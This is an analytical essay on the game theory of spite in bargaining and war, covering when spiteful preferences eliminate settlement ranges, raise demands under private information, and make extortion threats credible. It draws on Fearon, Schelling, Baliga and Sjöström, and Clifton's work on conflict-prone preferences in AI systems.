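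This depends on each state spreading its concern evenly across all the others. A state that measures itself against one rival puts the same weight on that rival whether the world has two states or two hundred, and the two find it as hard to settle as if no other states existed. The number of states should therefore matter less than whether any of them regards another as its main competitor.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated relative gains directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that the assumptions in Snidal's model let Snidal avoid the realists' arguments. He found a model of Powell's more constructive, but thought it left out other reasons why states might be sensitive to relative gains.

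A state that fears what a rival might later do with its gains is not strictly spiteful, because it does not want the rival to be poorer as an end in itself. In the formula, fear and spite narrow the range of acceptable settlements by the same amount. But a state that is only afraid should stop minding the rival's gains if it can be sure the rival will never use them against it, while a spiteful state would still mind them.

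Clifton makes the argument without algebra and applies it to AI systems. He treats spite as one of several conflict-prone preferences, all of which shrink the set of outcomes that agents prefer to conflict. He writes that harm to the counterpart partially offsets a spiteful agent's material costs. In the notation used here, the offset is partial as long as α is less than a/b. Above that level, the harm more than offsets the agent's costs.

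Clifton's main concern is that a smaller range makes the ordinary causes of conflict, such as over-optimism, more dangerous. In the running example without spite, there is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 percent. If both have a spite weight of 0.5, the limit falls to 106.7 percent, which they exceed if each puts its own chance above 53.3 percent.

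## How much spite rules out a settlement

In the running example, part of the original bargaining range remains even when one side has a spite weight of 3. More spite would narrow the range further, but whether it could eliminate the range depends on what the parties can transfer to each other. A party that can offer money, territory or concessions on other matters can satisfy a much more spiteful opponent than one that can only accept or refuse an even split.

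### When the parties can transfer anything

Suppose the prize is divisible and either side can also pay the other any amount from its other resources. They can then split the saving from not fighting, a + b, in any way. If A gets m of the saving and B gets n, A prefers to settle when m > αn and B when n > βm, as before.

Both gains must be positive. They add up to a positive amount, so they can't both be negative, and a spiteful or selfish party won't accept a loss that makes the other side better off. If both conditions hold, then m > αn and αn is at least αβm, so m > αβm, which is possible only if αβ is below 1. Conversely, if αβ is below 1, then α is smaller than 1/β, and the parties can choose a split in which m/n lies between the two. Both then prefer that split to fighting. (If β is zero, any split with m/n above α will do.) So a settlement exists exactly when

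αβ < 1

When only one party is spiteful, the product of the two spite weights is zero, so that party's spite never eliminates the settlement range on its own. In the running example, if A has a weight of 100 and B is selfish, A needs about 19.8 of the 20 that settling saves, and the range runs from 59.8 to 60. A small error in judging B's costs would be enough for the parties to miss a range that narrow.

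If B is slightly spiteful, the two can settle only if A's spite is below a certain limit. When B's weight is 0.25, A's must be below 4. If A's weight is 3, A needs three quarters of the saving and B needs a fifth, so they can settle on any amount for A from 55 to 56. If B's weight rises to 0.5, B will concede only 53.3 and A still needs 55, so they fight.

Once αβ is 1 or more, there is no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, whatever the odds or costs of the fight.

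When the product is exactly 1, β equals 1/α, and B's utility becomes

B's payoff − (A's payoff)/α = −(A's utility)/α

Anything that raises A's utility therefore lowers B's. Suppose A's weight is 2 and B's is 0.5. Fighting, which leaves each with 40, gives A a utility of −40 and B a utility of 20. If they settle with 55 for A and 45 for B, A's utility rises to −35 and B's falls to 17.5. At a split of 53.3 to 46.7, both are indifferent between settling and fighting, and any other division makes one better off and the other worse off. Moving between any other two outcomes, including gambles, also can't help one party without hurting the other, so no negotiation can make both better off.

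When αβ, the product of A's and B's spite weights, is above 1, the parties can again agree on some changes, but only ones that leave both poorer. If both weights are 2 and each party loses 10, each one's utility rises by 10. They would rather fight than split the prize evenly, and both would favour a plan for each to burn 10 of its own resources. But if A lost 30 and B lost 10, A's utility would fall by 10. Both gain when the ratio of A's loss to B's is between 1/β and α, a range that exists only when αβ is above 1.

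*Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) gives an example called the "Hateful Society". Two people have one unit of each of two goods to share, and each person's utility is their own enjoyment minus twice the other's. If neither consumes anything, both get zero. Their utilities add up to minus their total enjoyment, so if they consume anything, at least one of them must end up below zero. Consuming nothing is therefore efficient.

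To exclude such cases, Dufwenberg and colleagues impose a condition called social monotonicity, which requires that any additional resources can be divided so that everyone is better off. For two parties with fixed spite weights, this is the same as requiring αβ to be below 1, because the costs saved by not fighting are additional resources. They show that under this condition every efficient outcome is also efficient when judged only by what each person consumes. Two parties who meet the condition can therefore always improve on a wasteful outcome, though they may not agree on how.

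A mediator who wanted to satisfy both parties would face the same limit. Heifetz and colleagues consider a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities. In the notation used here, this planner wants both parties to be richer only if the weight on B's utility, divided by the weight on A's, lies between α and 1/β. This interval narrows as αβ approaches 1. When αβ exceeds 1, any planner who gives both utilities positive weight wants at least one party to be poorer.

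### A party that only wants the other to lose

As A's spite weight grows, the least it will accept approaches p + b, which is the most that a selfish B will concede. At the limit, A cares only about minimizing B's payoff, and the range shrinks to a single point. In the running example, that point is 60, where B receives the 40 it expects from fighting and both sides are indifferent between settling and fighting. Any spite on B's side removes this point too. With a weight of 0.01, for example, B will concede at most 59.8.

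Research on auctions often measures spite on a scale that includes players who care only about the opponent's loss. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham study bidders who maximize a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* defines a player's utility as (1 − c) times its own profit minus c times its opponent's profit, where c is between 0 and 1. It calls a player with c = 1 "malicious", since only the opponent's loss matters to that player.

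Dividing this utility by 1 − c shows that the spite weight α equals c/(1 − c). A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a coefficient c of 1/3, and a weight of 3 to a c of 3/4. Each party needs at least a fraction c of the saving, so a settlement exists when the two parties' coefficients add up to less than 1. A malicious player needs the whole saving before it will settle.

In Clifton's version of pure spite, A minimizes B's *utility*. If B is selfish, this is the same as minimizing B's payoff. But if B is spiteful, B's utility also falls when A gets richer, so A has some interest in its own payoff. If B's weight is β, A's weight is 1/β (for example, 2 if B's is 0.5). The product of the two weights is then exactly 1, so the parties' preferences are strictly opposed.

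Clifton considers pure spite quite unlikely. This is reasonable when the other party is selfish, because A's weight on spite would then have to be unlimited. But if each party cares only about the gap between their payoffs, both weights are 1, and each party in effect tries to minimize the other's utility. Two moderately spiteful parties can therefore have strictly opposed preferences, even though neither would be extreme against a selfish opponent.

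### When the prize is all there is to give

If a fight would be very costly to B, satisfying a spiteful A may take more than the whole prize. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a prize of 100, and fighting costs A 10 and B 90. A expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight, and B expects 50 − 90 = −40, a loss of 40 from what it already owns. A selfish B would give up the prize and pay up to 40 more to avoid fighting. If B can make such payments, a selfish A and B could agree on any settlement that gives A between 40 and 140.

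B may be unable to pay, however, because its losses in a fight would be lives, or buildings that A has no use for. Then the most that A can get from a settlement is the whole prize of 100, which leaves B with nothing. If A fights, it expects 40, which is 60 less, but B expects −40 instead of 0. A prefers to fight if 40α is more than 60, so if its spite weight α is above 1.5, it will turn down the entire prize for an even chance of winning it.

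The general condition for A to prefer fighting to taking everything is

α > (1 − p + a) / (b − (1 − p))

The numerator is what A gives up by fighting instead of taking everything, and the denominator is how far below zero the fight would take B. If B expects to end up with something from a fight, no amount of spite makes A turn down the whole prize, because fighting would leave B better off than giving it up. In the running example B expects 40 from a fight, so the limit on payments makes no difference.

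The more harm a fight does to B, the less spite A needs to rule out a settlement. If B's cost is 150 instead of 90, the threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and at a cost of 300 it is 0.24. At even odds, a weight below 1 is enough only when B's cost exceeds A's by more than the value of the prize. If the fight costs each side 1,000, for example, the threshold is about 1.1.

A's strength also matters here, although it had no effect when the parties could transfer anything. With B's cost at 90, raising A's chance of winning to 80 percent lowers the threshold from 1.5 to about 0.43. A stronger A gives up less by fighting, because it would probably win the prize anyway, and the fight leaves B further below zero.

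If B can't transfer its other resources but can destroy them, a settlement may still exist. Suppose A's weight is 3, A takes the whole prize, and B destroys 30 of its own property. A's utility is 100 + 90 = 190, compared with 40 + 120 = 160 from fighting, and B ends up with −30 instead of −40. Both sides prefer such a settlement to fighting if B destroys between 20 and 40. The destruction is wasteful, but less so than fighting. A selfish A would have no reason to ask for the destruction.

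Fearon gives examples of states making or considering side payments. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. But Fearon adds that the rise of nationalism made it harder for leaders to trade territory, because of the political consequences at home. Limits like this matter more when one party is spiteful, since a selfish A in the example above would have settled for 40 and needed no extra payment.

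### When only one division is on offer

Sometimes a law, a custom or an earlier agreement allows only one division, so the parties can't choose the terms. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody thought of proposing it.

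If the only alternative to fighting is one fixed division, A prefers to fight when its spite weight exceeds

A's loss from fighting / B's loss from fighting

Both losses are measured from the division on offer. With an even split and costs of 10 each, fighting would take each side from 50 to 40, so the threshold is 10/10 = 1. If fighting costs B 40 instead, the threshold is 10/40 = 0.25.

The threshold also depends on the terms. If A has 45 and B has 55 and fighting costs each side 10, A would lose 5 and B would lose 15, so A fights if its weight is above one third. If A has 58, it would lose 18 and B would lose only 2, so A fights only if its weight is above 9. But B then fights if its weight is above 2/18, or about 0.11. The two thresholds always multiply to 1 because they are reciprocals. So whenever αβ is below 1, parties who can choose their terms can settle on a division at which neither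 weight exceeds its threshold. With weights of 3 for A and 0.25 for B, a division of 55.5 to 44.5 works because the thresholds are about 3.4 and 0.29.

The table shows how spiteful A must be to prefer fighting to every available settlement, assuming that B is selfish, the odds are even and fighting costs A 10. "None" means that no spite weight is high enough.

| B's cost of fighting | Any payment possible | Prize only | Even split only |
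| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | None | None | 1 |
| 40 | None | None | 0.25 |
| 60 | None | 6 | 0.17 |
| 90 | None | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 150 | None | 0.6 | 0.07 |

Clifton describes conflict that is literally costless for one agent as an unlikely extreme, and he treats it as equivalent to there being no outcome that all parties prefer to conflict. In this model, the two conditions are different. A's felt cost of fighting, which counts B's losses as gains, falls to zero when α equals a/b. If fighting costs A 10 and B 40, that weight is only 0.25, which is not extreme. But A would still prefer some settlements to fighting if the parties could divide the prize unevenly, because A's reservation share would be 50 and B would concede up to 90.

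Clifton's judgement therefore fits disputes in which one side is selfish and payments are unlimited. When the terms are rigid or a fight could do enormous harm to one side, a modest spite weight can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. How often this happens depends partly on how spiteful real parties are, on which experiments offer some evidence.

Spite has a similar effect in markets with rigid terms. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (Lombardi and Tonin, 2018) describes a market where traders on two sides offer quantities of what they own, and the ratio of the total offers sets the price. In one example with two traders on each side, the two on one side put a spite weight of 0.5 on each of the two opposite them, who are selfish. The only equilibrium is no trade, even though trade would bring large gains. A spiteful trader can't demand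 a bigger share of the gains in return for taking part, because any offer it makes also benefits the other side.

In a perfectly competitive market, by contrast, Dufwenberg and colleagues find that this kind of spite does not affect behaviour. Each trader takes prices as given and cannot affect the others by buying or selling less.

Spite also makes a fixed division harder to keep when one party can seize everything. *Peaceability and Conflict* (Critoph and Hotte, 2022) models two players who can either respect a fixed sharing rule or contest it. If only one contests, that player takes the whole prize but bears a psychological cost. Peace is an equilibrium only if each player's psychological cost is greater than the other's share, so with an even split of 100, both costs must exceed 50. Critoph and Hotte mention in a footnote that hatred could turn this cost into a benefit, but leave the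 possibility for future work. Adding a spite weight α to their model multiplies the required cost by 1 + α, because a spiteful player also gains from the other's loss. With a weight of 0.5, a player would respect the even split only if the psychological cost of contesting it exceeded 75.

### When more of the prize is not always better

The condition αβ < 1 still applies when payoffs aren't linear in the parties' shares, as when the parties dislike risk. Suppose each party's payoff follows a curve that rises with its share, and some divisions would be better for both than fighting if neither were spiteful. At one end of the range of such divisions, A gains nothing from settling, and at the other end B gains nothing. Between them, the ratio of A's gain to B's takes every positive value, so, as before, some division gives a ratio between α and 1/β.

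It can fail if a larger share stops being better. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) presents evidence that leaders are sometimes most popular when a disputed good is divided 50–50. So a leader who wants to stay popular may do worse with a settlement that gives the country 60 percent than with one that gives it 50 percent.

Suppose that A's leader gets a payoff equal to A's share up to 50, and loses 2 for each point above that. Fighting is still worth 40 to each side. If neither side is spiteful, both prefer any division between 40 and 55 to fighting. But if the leader has a spite weight of 1 or more, no division is better than fighting for both, even if B is not spiteful. At an even split, each side gains 10 by settling, and any other division lowers the ratio of A's gain to B's. At 52, for example, A gains 6 and B gains 8. The threshold is therefore the same as if the even split were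 the only division available, even though the prize is fully divisible.

Trager also finds that belligerent rhetoric by foreign leaders makes a compromise look imposed, which gives leaders more political reason to go to war. If such rhetoric lowered the leader's payoff for an even split from 50 to 45, the leader would gain only 5 by settling while B would gain 10, and a spite weight of 0.5 would be enough to make the leader refuse the split.

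### How spite differs from a taste for gambling

Two sides that like risk may also have no division they both prefer to fighting, but only if their taste for risk is strong enough. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes on Fearon's model, gives an example in which one nation wins with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6. The whole prize is worth 1, and war lowers each nation's payoff by 0.2. If each nation values a share at face value, both prefer any division that gives the first nation between 20 and 60 percent of the prize to war. If each values a share x at x to the power of 1.5, the range shrinks to about 34 to 46 percent. If each values it at x squared, no division is better than war for both.

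Unlike spite, a taste for gambling on one side is enough to rule out a settlement even if the prize is divisible and the other party has ordinary preferences. The gambler described earlier, who needed about 63 of the 100, could not settle even with a B that takes shares at face value, since such a B will concede at most 60. A settlement at B's limit leaves B no better off than fighting. A spiteful A has no reason to refuse it, because B does equally badly either way and A itself does better. But a gambler may value even this settlement less than the chance of winning everything.

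A coin toss for the whole prize would satisfy this pair, as it would two gamblers, but two parties with spite weights of 2 would refuse it. The toss gives each an expected 50 and a utility of −50, whereas fighting gives each an expected 40 and a utility of −40. When αβ is 1 or more, no lottery over the prize gives both sides a better outcome than fighting, because peace would leave the other side too well off.

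When both parties are risk-seeking and very spiteful, spite can make them settle instead of fight, the reverse of its usual effect. Suppose each values a share x at x squared and has a spite weight of 2, so it subtracts twice the other's payoff from its own. An even split gives each a payoff of 0.25 and a utility of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Fighting gives each a payoff of 0.4 and a utility of 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. They therefore prefer the even split, which both would have refused without spite. Each accepts a lower payoff because the other's payoff also falls, and the other's loss counts twice as much as its own.

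The two motives may also have the same source. If people experience being behind as a loss, they may take risks to escape it, as they often do with other losses. Miettinen et al. (2019) point out that the disadvantaged side would then escalate a conflict more when the results of escalation were riskier, whereas risk aversion would lead it to escalate less. The disadvantaged side might refuse a modest settlement both because it resents the other's lead and because it wants a chance to overturn it, and the refusal alone wouldn't show how strong either motive was.

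## Why a spiteful proposer ends up fighting more often

A narrower bargaining range does not cause a fight by itself. If only A is spiteful in the running example, with a weight of 0.5, both sides still prefer any split that gives A between 46.7 and 60 to fighting. Suppose A makes one demand, B must accept it or fight, and A knows that a fight would cost B 10. A demands 60, or slightly less, and B accepts. A would make the same demand if it were selfish or if its spite weight were 50.

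Fights become possible when A does not know how far B will yield. A higher demand then brings A more if B accepts it, but B is more likely to refuse. Macé and colleagues trace costly conflict to this trade-off between risk and reward. Baliga and Sjöström's survey gives an example, taken from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, of misjudging that risk. In January 1778 Joseph of Austria sent troops into Bavaria, predicting that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight over it, but Frederick did.

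### One demand and an unknown cost

The prize is still 100, the odds are still even and A's cost is still 10, but B's cost is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only B knows it. A selfish B expects 50 minus its cost from fighting, so it accepts a demand of x if its cost is at least x − 50. The chance of a refusal is therefore (x − 50)/40, which rises from 0 at a demand of 50 to 1 at a demand of 90.

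If a selfish A raises its demand x by 1, it gets 1 more whenever B accepts, which happens with probability (90 − x)/40. The increase also raises the chance of a refusal by 1/40, and A loses x − 40 when B refuses, because it gets 40 from the fight instead of x. The expected gain and loss are equal when 90 − x = x − 40, so A demands 65 and fights the 37.5 percent of Bs whose cost of fighting is below 15.

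If A has a spite weight of α, each extra unit it takes is worth 1 + α, because B loses that unit. The loss from the extra refusals does not change. They come from a B whose cost is exactly x − 50, and this B does equally well by accepting or fighting, so its refusal brings no loss of B's for A to enjoy. A's best demand now satisfies

(1 + α)(90 − x) = x − 40

In the results table, "expected destruction" is the average amount the two sides together lose from fighting, counting settlements as zero.

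| A's spite weight | A's demand | Chance of a fight | Expected destruction | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65 | 37.5% | 6.6 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50% | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| 1 | 73.3 | 58.3% | 12.6 | 53.9 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 75% | 18.8 | 50 | 31.3 |

As A's spite weight grows, destruction rises faster than the chance of a fight, because A's higher demands also provoke responders who have more to lose. A weight of 0.5 lowers A's payoff by only about 0.6 and B's by about 2.8. At higher weights, A's demand approaches 90 and a fight becomes almost certain, even though for every possible B there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

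A's pleasure in B's losses raises its demand more than its resentment of B's share does. If A minded B's share of the prize but did not care what fighting cost B, its demand would rise from 65 to 66.7 at a weight of 0.5 and to 67.5 at a weight of 1. If A enjoyed B's costs of fighting but did not mind B's share, it would demand 70 at a weight of 0.5 and 80 at a weight of 1. Minding B's share alone never pushes the demand past 70, because a demand of 70 already wins A the largest share of the prize on average.

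Spite can also create a risk of fighting where there was none. Suppose B's cost of fighting lies between 20 and 50. A selfish A demands 70, which every B accepts. With a spite weight α of 0.5, A demands 76 and a fifth of responders refuse. With a weight of 1, A demands 80 and a third refuse. In general, A risks a fight only if the spread of B's possible costs, multiplied by 1 + α, is larger than the two sides' smallest possible combined cost of fighting. Here both the spread and the smallest combined cost are 30, so any spite is enough. Baliga and Sjöström prove the same condition for selfish parties, in a version where each side has a private cost of attacking.

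### More offers, or a mediator

The model assumes that A can make only one offer. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that real crises often end peacefully after several offers and counteroffers. For example, the six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme began in 2003 and went through a number of offers and counteroffers before an agreement in February 2007.

Suppose that A can make one more demand after a refusal, and that B did not expect this when it refused. A selfish A whose demand of 65 has failed knows that B's cost is below 15. It lowers its demand to 52.5, and the chance that the dispute ends in a fight falls from 37.5 percent to about 6. With a spite weight of 0.5, A goes down only from 70 to 58, and the chance falls from 50 percent to 20. So the second offer helps in both cases, but the spiteful A is now about three times as likely to end up fighting, where before it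 was only a third more likely. (If B did expect a better offer, it would refuse the first demand more often, and some of the benefit would disappear.)

A mediator could help by making the proposal in A's place and dividing the prize according to each side's odds of winning a fight. Selfish parties accept this split whatever a fight would cost them. In the example, each side gets 50. Compared with fighting, the split leaves A better off by 10 and B by 20 on average, so a spiteful A prefers it only if the weight A puts on B's losses is below 0.5.

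Above that weight, no procedure can guarantee peace. If B's cost of fighting is close to zero, B will not accept less than about 50. If the mediator gave B a smaller share when its cost was higher, B would claim that its cost was low. B must therefore get at least about 50 whatever its cost, and A would rather fight than accept the rest. In Baliga and Sjöström's analysis of selfish parties, private information rules out a guaranteed peace only when it concerns military strength, because a party's payoff from fighting then depends on something only its opponent knows. With spite, private information about costs can rule it out too, because A's payoff from fighting also depends on how much the fight would hurt B.

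### When the responder is spiteful

Now let A be selfish and give B a spite weight of β, which A knows. B will concede at most

50 + (b − 10β)/(1 + β)

where b is B's cost of fighting. If β is 0.5 and A keeps demanding 65, B refuses whenever its cost is below 27.5, which is 69 percent of the time. But A has a reason to ask for less. Its best demand is now 56.7, which B refuses if its cost is below 15, so the chance of a fight is 37.5 percent, exactly as it was without spite.

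The chance of a fight is the same at any value of β, the weight B puts on spite. A spiteful B insists on a fixed fraction of what the two sides save by not fighting, which is a third when β is 0.5. A then gains two thirds of what it would have gained from selfish responders with the same costs, whichever types of B it aims its demand at. Because the gain shrinks by the same proportion in every case, A's best target stays the same, whatever A believes about B's cost. B's spite therefore lowers the demand it faces without causing any extra fights.

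When A and B both have a spite weight of 0.5, A demands 62.2 and they fight 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when only A is spiteful. B's spite reduces what A can win by settling, but A enjoys B's losses in a fight as much as before. They always fight once the product of the weights reaches 1, as it does when both weights are 1.

### When A does not know how spiteful B is

Suppose A is selfish and knows that fighting would cost B 20, but doesn't know whether B is spiteful. One responder in three has a spite weight of 1, and the others are selfish. A selfish B concedes up to 70, and a spiteful one only up to 55. If A demands 55, every B accepts. If A demands 70, it gets 70 two thirds of the time and 40 from fighting the rest of the time, an average of 60. So A demands 70, and a third of these disputes end in a fight.

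Fights would not occur if all responders were selfish, because A could safely demand 70, or if all were spiteful, because A would demand 55. When the two types are mixed, A risks demanding 70 as long as fewer than half of responders are spiteful. Fights therefore become more common as spite spreads up to that point, and then stop. Mild spite leads to fights in fewer cases here than strong spite does. If the spiteful minority has a weight of 0.25, it will concede up to 64, and A demands more than that only if fewer than one in five responders is spiteful.

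A's own spite makes it more willing to risk a fight. With a spite weight of 0.5, A prefers to demand 70 as long as fewer than three quarters of responders have a weight of 1.

A spiteful B with a cost of 20 and a weight of 1 behaves towards A just like a selfish B with a cost of 5, because both concede up to 55. Uncertainty about spite is therefore equivalent to uncertainty about costs, which Baliga and Sjöström analyse for a responder whose cost is either high or low. In their model the proposer takes the risk if

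(chance of the high cost × high cost) − (chance of the low cost × proposer's own cost) > low cost

In the example the left side is 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 10 = 10, which is more than 5. If A made the safe demand, a selfish B would keep 45, although it would have accepted 30. Economists call this extra 15 an information rent, and A risks a fight to avoid giving it to B. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no other way of bargaining would serve the proposer better, given that B can hide its type and is always free to fight.

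Whether a responder's toughness brings it better terms or more fights thus depends on what the proposer knows. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) models bargaining between actors whose preferences over conflict can differ from their material payoffs. It finds that being tougher than those payoffs warrant brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, review a theory by Abreu and Gul in which the mere possibility that a party will never concede makes its opponent give way sooner. When Embrey and colleagues tested the theory in the laboratory, subjects responded to that possibility, but they also made more aggressive demands and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicted. The experiment concerned stubbornness, which need not come from spite, but a proposer faces a similar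 problem with either kind of opponent.

### Committing to a demand in advance

The same trade-off arises when both sides irrevocably commit to demands before either knows the other's. Suppose fighting costs each side 10, and A thinks B's demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. If the two demands total 100 or less, A gets what it demanded and B gets the rest. If they total more, the two sides fight.

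A's best demand is halfway between its reservation share and 60, the point beyond which a clash is certain. A selfish A has a reservation share of 40, so it demands 50 and the two sides clash half of the time. A spite weight of 0.5 raises A's reservation share to 46.7, so it demands 53.3 and they clash two thirds of the time. With a weight of 1, A demands 55 and they clash three quarters of the time. In this case, spite leads directly to more fighting by narrowing the range of possible settlements.

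But this calculation holds B's behaviour fixed, and B may act differently if it knows that A is spiteful. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, analyse a game in which both sides choose at the same time. Each can leave an existing division alone or challenge it by committing to a larger share. If only one side challenges, it demands and gets the most the other will concede. If both challenge, they fight. Challenging also carries a separate penalty, such as sanctions or lost goodwill, and each side knows only the size of its own penalty.

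Researchers have found that when the two sides are alike, a higher cost of fighting makes conflict more likely at first and then less likely. A side that has been challenged gives up more to avoid a costlier fight, so challenging brings a larger gain. Once the challenged side would hand over everything rather than fight, any further increase in the cost only makes a clash worse, and both sides become more cautious.

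They suggest this may explain why the Cold War saw so many provocations even though a major war would have been disastrous. Khrushchev aided the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would back down if presented with a fait accompli.

In a numerical example, each side holds 50 of the prize, and the cost of making a challenge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If neither side is spiteful, the results are as follows.

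| Cost of fighting to each side | Chance that a given side challenges | Chance of a fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 90 | 26.3% | 6.9% |

If both sides have a spite weight of 0.5 and fighting costs each of them 10, a challenged side will concede only 3.3. Because the challenger also values the other side's loss, this concession is worth 5 to it, whereas a selfish challenger could have gained 10. Spite here has exactly the same effect as halving the cost of fighting. Each side challenges only 4.8 percent of the time, and spite lowers the chance of a fight from 0.8 percent to 0.2 percent. When fighting costs each side 90, spite instead raises the chance of a fight from 6.9 percent to 9.6 percent.

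If only A is spiteful, with the same weight and a cost of 10, it challenges 14.6 percent of the time instead of 9.1. B challenges only 2.8 percent of the time, because it can extract little from A, so the chance of a fight falls to about 0.4 percent. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar effect when one side invests in missile defence or other protection that lowers its own cost of fighting. If that cost is already low, the investment discourages the opponent, because the investor will now concede less, but does not make the investor more aggressive. Spite also discourages the opponent, but it makes the spiteful side more aggressive, because everything it takes from the other is worth more to it.

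B may not hold back, because A's greater aggressiveness could draw it into challenging too. Baliga and Sjöström find that when the losses from fighting are small, moving first brings a large military advantage, and each side values the territory it holds more than the territory it could gain, each is more inclined to challenge if it expects the other to.

Spite that makes fights less costly to a party therefore does not necessarily make them more likely. Macé and colleagues also note that spite does not by definition increase the expected costs of conflict. Even with a single demand and no commitments, it matters whose cost falls. Suppose neither side is spiteful. If A's cost fell from 10 to 5, A would demand 67.5 and the chance of a fight would rise from 37.5 to 43.8 percent. If instead B's possible costs ran from 0 to 20 rather than 0 to 40, A would demand only 55 and the chance would fall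 to 25 percent, because an opponent with less to lose concedes less, so A would gain less by risking a refusal.

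## When carrying out a threat is no longer a sacrifice

In an earlier example, a selfish A held 45 of the prize and threatened to fight for another 10. B could safely refuse because A would have lost 5 by fighting, even though B would have lost 15. If A has a spite weight of at least one third, B's loss makes up for A's own, so B can't dismiss the threat.

### The cost-to-harm ratio

Suppose A demands a payment t, and B pays or refuses. If B refuses, A can do harm h to B at a cost of k to itself, or do nothing. We start with A's decision, because B's depends on it. After a refusal, A can no longer obtain t by doing the harm. It only compares the cost k with the value it puts on B's loss, which is αh. So A carries out the threat when

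α ≥ k/h

The spite weight needed is the ratio of the cost to the harm. Spending 5 to destroy 50 takes a weight of only 0.1.

If A is selfish, its weight is zero, so any one-off threat it would lose by carrying out is empty, as in the standard theory. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) show that a threatener that can't bind itself to carry out such a threat gets no money from it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) called this a built-in implausibility of threats.

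When a party can do a lot of harm while losing little itself, it can be spiteful enough to carry out threats and still bargain almost like a selfish one. In the running example, a spite weight of 0.1 raises the least A will accept only from 40 to 41.8, but it is enough for A to give up 5 to destroy 50 of the other party's payoff.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a more lopsided case. Alice and Bb each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to her. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Alice would press the button if the weight she put on Bob's loss were 0.05 or more.

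Bob may have a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to retaliate, pressing her button costs Alice $2,500 in total and costs Bob $11,000, so she must put a weight of about 0.23 on his losses to be willing to press it. But Bob's threat to retaliate is credible only if he puts a weight of at least 0.5 on Alice's losses, since he would give up $1,000 to destroy $2,000 of hers. If Alice knows that Bob is selfish, his button does not deter her.

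### How much B will pay

A selfish B pays any amount up to h if it is sure that A will carry out the threat when refused. This assumes for now that a spiteful A would hold back after receiving the money, which is a separate question.

A spiteful B also counts what happens to A. If it pays t, it loses t and A gains t, which lowers B's utility by (1 + β)t. If it refuses, it loses h but A loses k, which lowers B's utility by h − βk. B therefore pays at most

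(h − βk)/(1 + β)

If A threatens a harm of 50 that would cost A 5 to inflict, a selfish B pays up to 50 to avoid it, a B with a spite weight of 0.5 pays up to 31.7, and a B with a weight of 1 pays up to 22.5. The limit falls mostly because B dislikes enriching A. If B disliked that but didn't care about A's cost of inflicting the harm, its limit at a weight of 0.5 would rise only to 33.3.

B refuses to pay anything at all only if its weight is at least h/k, here 10. So when carrying out the threat costs A little compared with the harm it does to B, A needs very little spite to be credible, while B needs a great deal to be immune to the threat. Bob would give Alice her $1,000 unless his weight was above 6.

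The most B will pay doesn't depend on α, so once A's weight passes the threshold, more spite doesn't increase what a threat of a given size can extract. It does raise the smallest payment that A would prefer to doing the harm. With a weight of 0.5, destroying 50 at a cost of 5 is worth 20 to A, and each unit B pays is worth 1.5, so A needs at least 13.3. If B's weight is also 0.5, both prefer any payment between 13.3 and 31.7 to the threat being carried out. This range disappears when αβ reaches 1, the same limit that applied to dividing a prize.

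In practice B's limit is often lower, because paying can lead to further losses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that someone who gives in to a demand for $10,000 may attract further threats and so lose much more than $10,000. If paying brings B extra losses of g, a selfish B pays only up to h − g.

### Credibility without spite

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) discusses how a party can make others believe a threat it would rather not carry out. It might pretend to want revenge badly enough to ignore the damage to itself, an option he says is "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful".

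A party without that motive can still have reason to carry out a threat if its reputation is at stake. If A would lose R in future dealings by backing down, it carries out the threat when αh + R is at least k, so spite and reputation can each make up for a lack of the other. With a harm of 50 and a cost of 5, a selfish A needs 5 of reputation at stake, while an A with a spite weight of 0.06 needs only 2.

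Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first few teaches the target to believe the rest. A donor who threatens to end all aid may not be believed, but one who cuts the aid a little after each misuse probably will be. This only helps a threatener that expects further dealings. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also suggests that following through earns the threatener a reputation for ruthlessness but scares off people who might have cooperated with it. Its guess is that the overall effect on the threatener is usually bad.

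Binding commitment works even in a single encounter. A might sign a contract with a third party that penalizes it for backing down, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Schelling points out that after a refusal both sides want to undo the commitment, since carrying it out would hurt them both for no purpose. Any loophole that B can see weakens the threat, so A has to specify in advance exactly which acts it will punish. A threatener with αh above k has no wish to escape, so it can leave its terms vague, and B gains nothing by finding a loophole for it.

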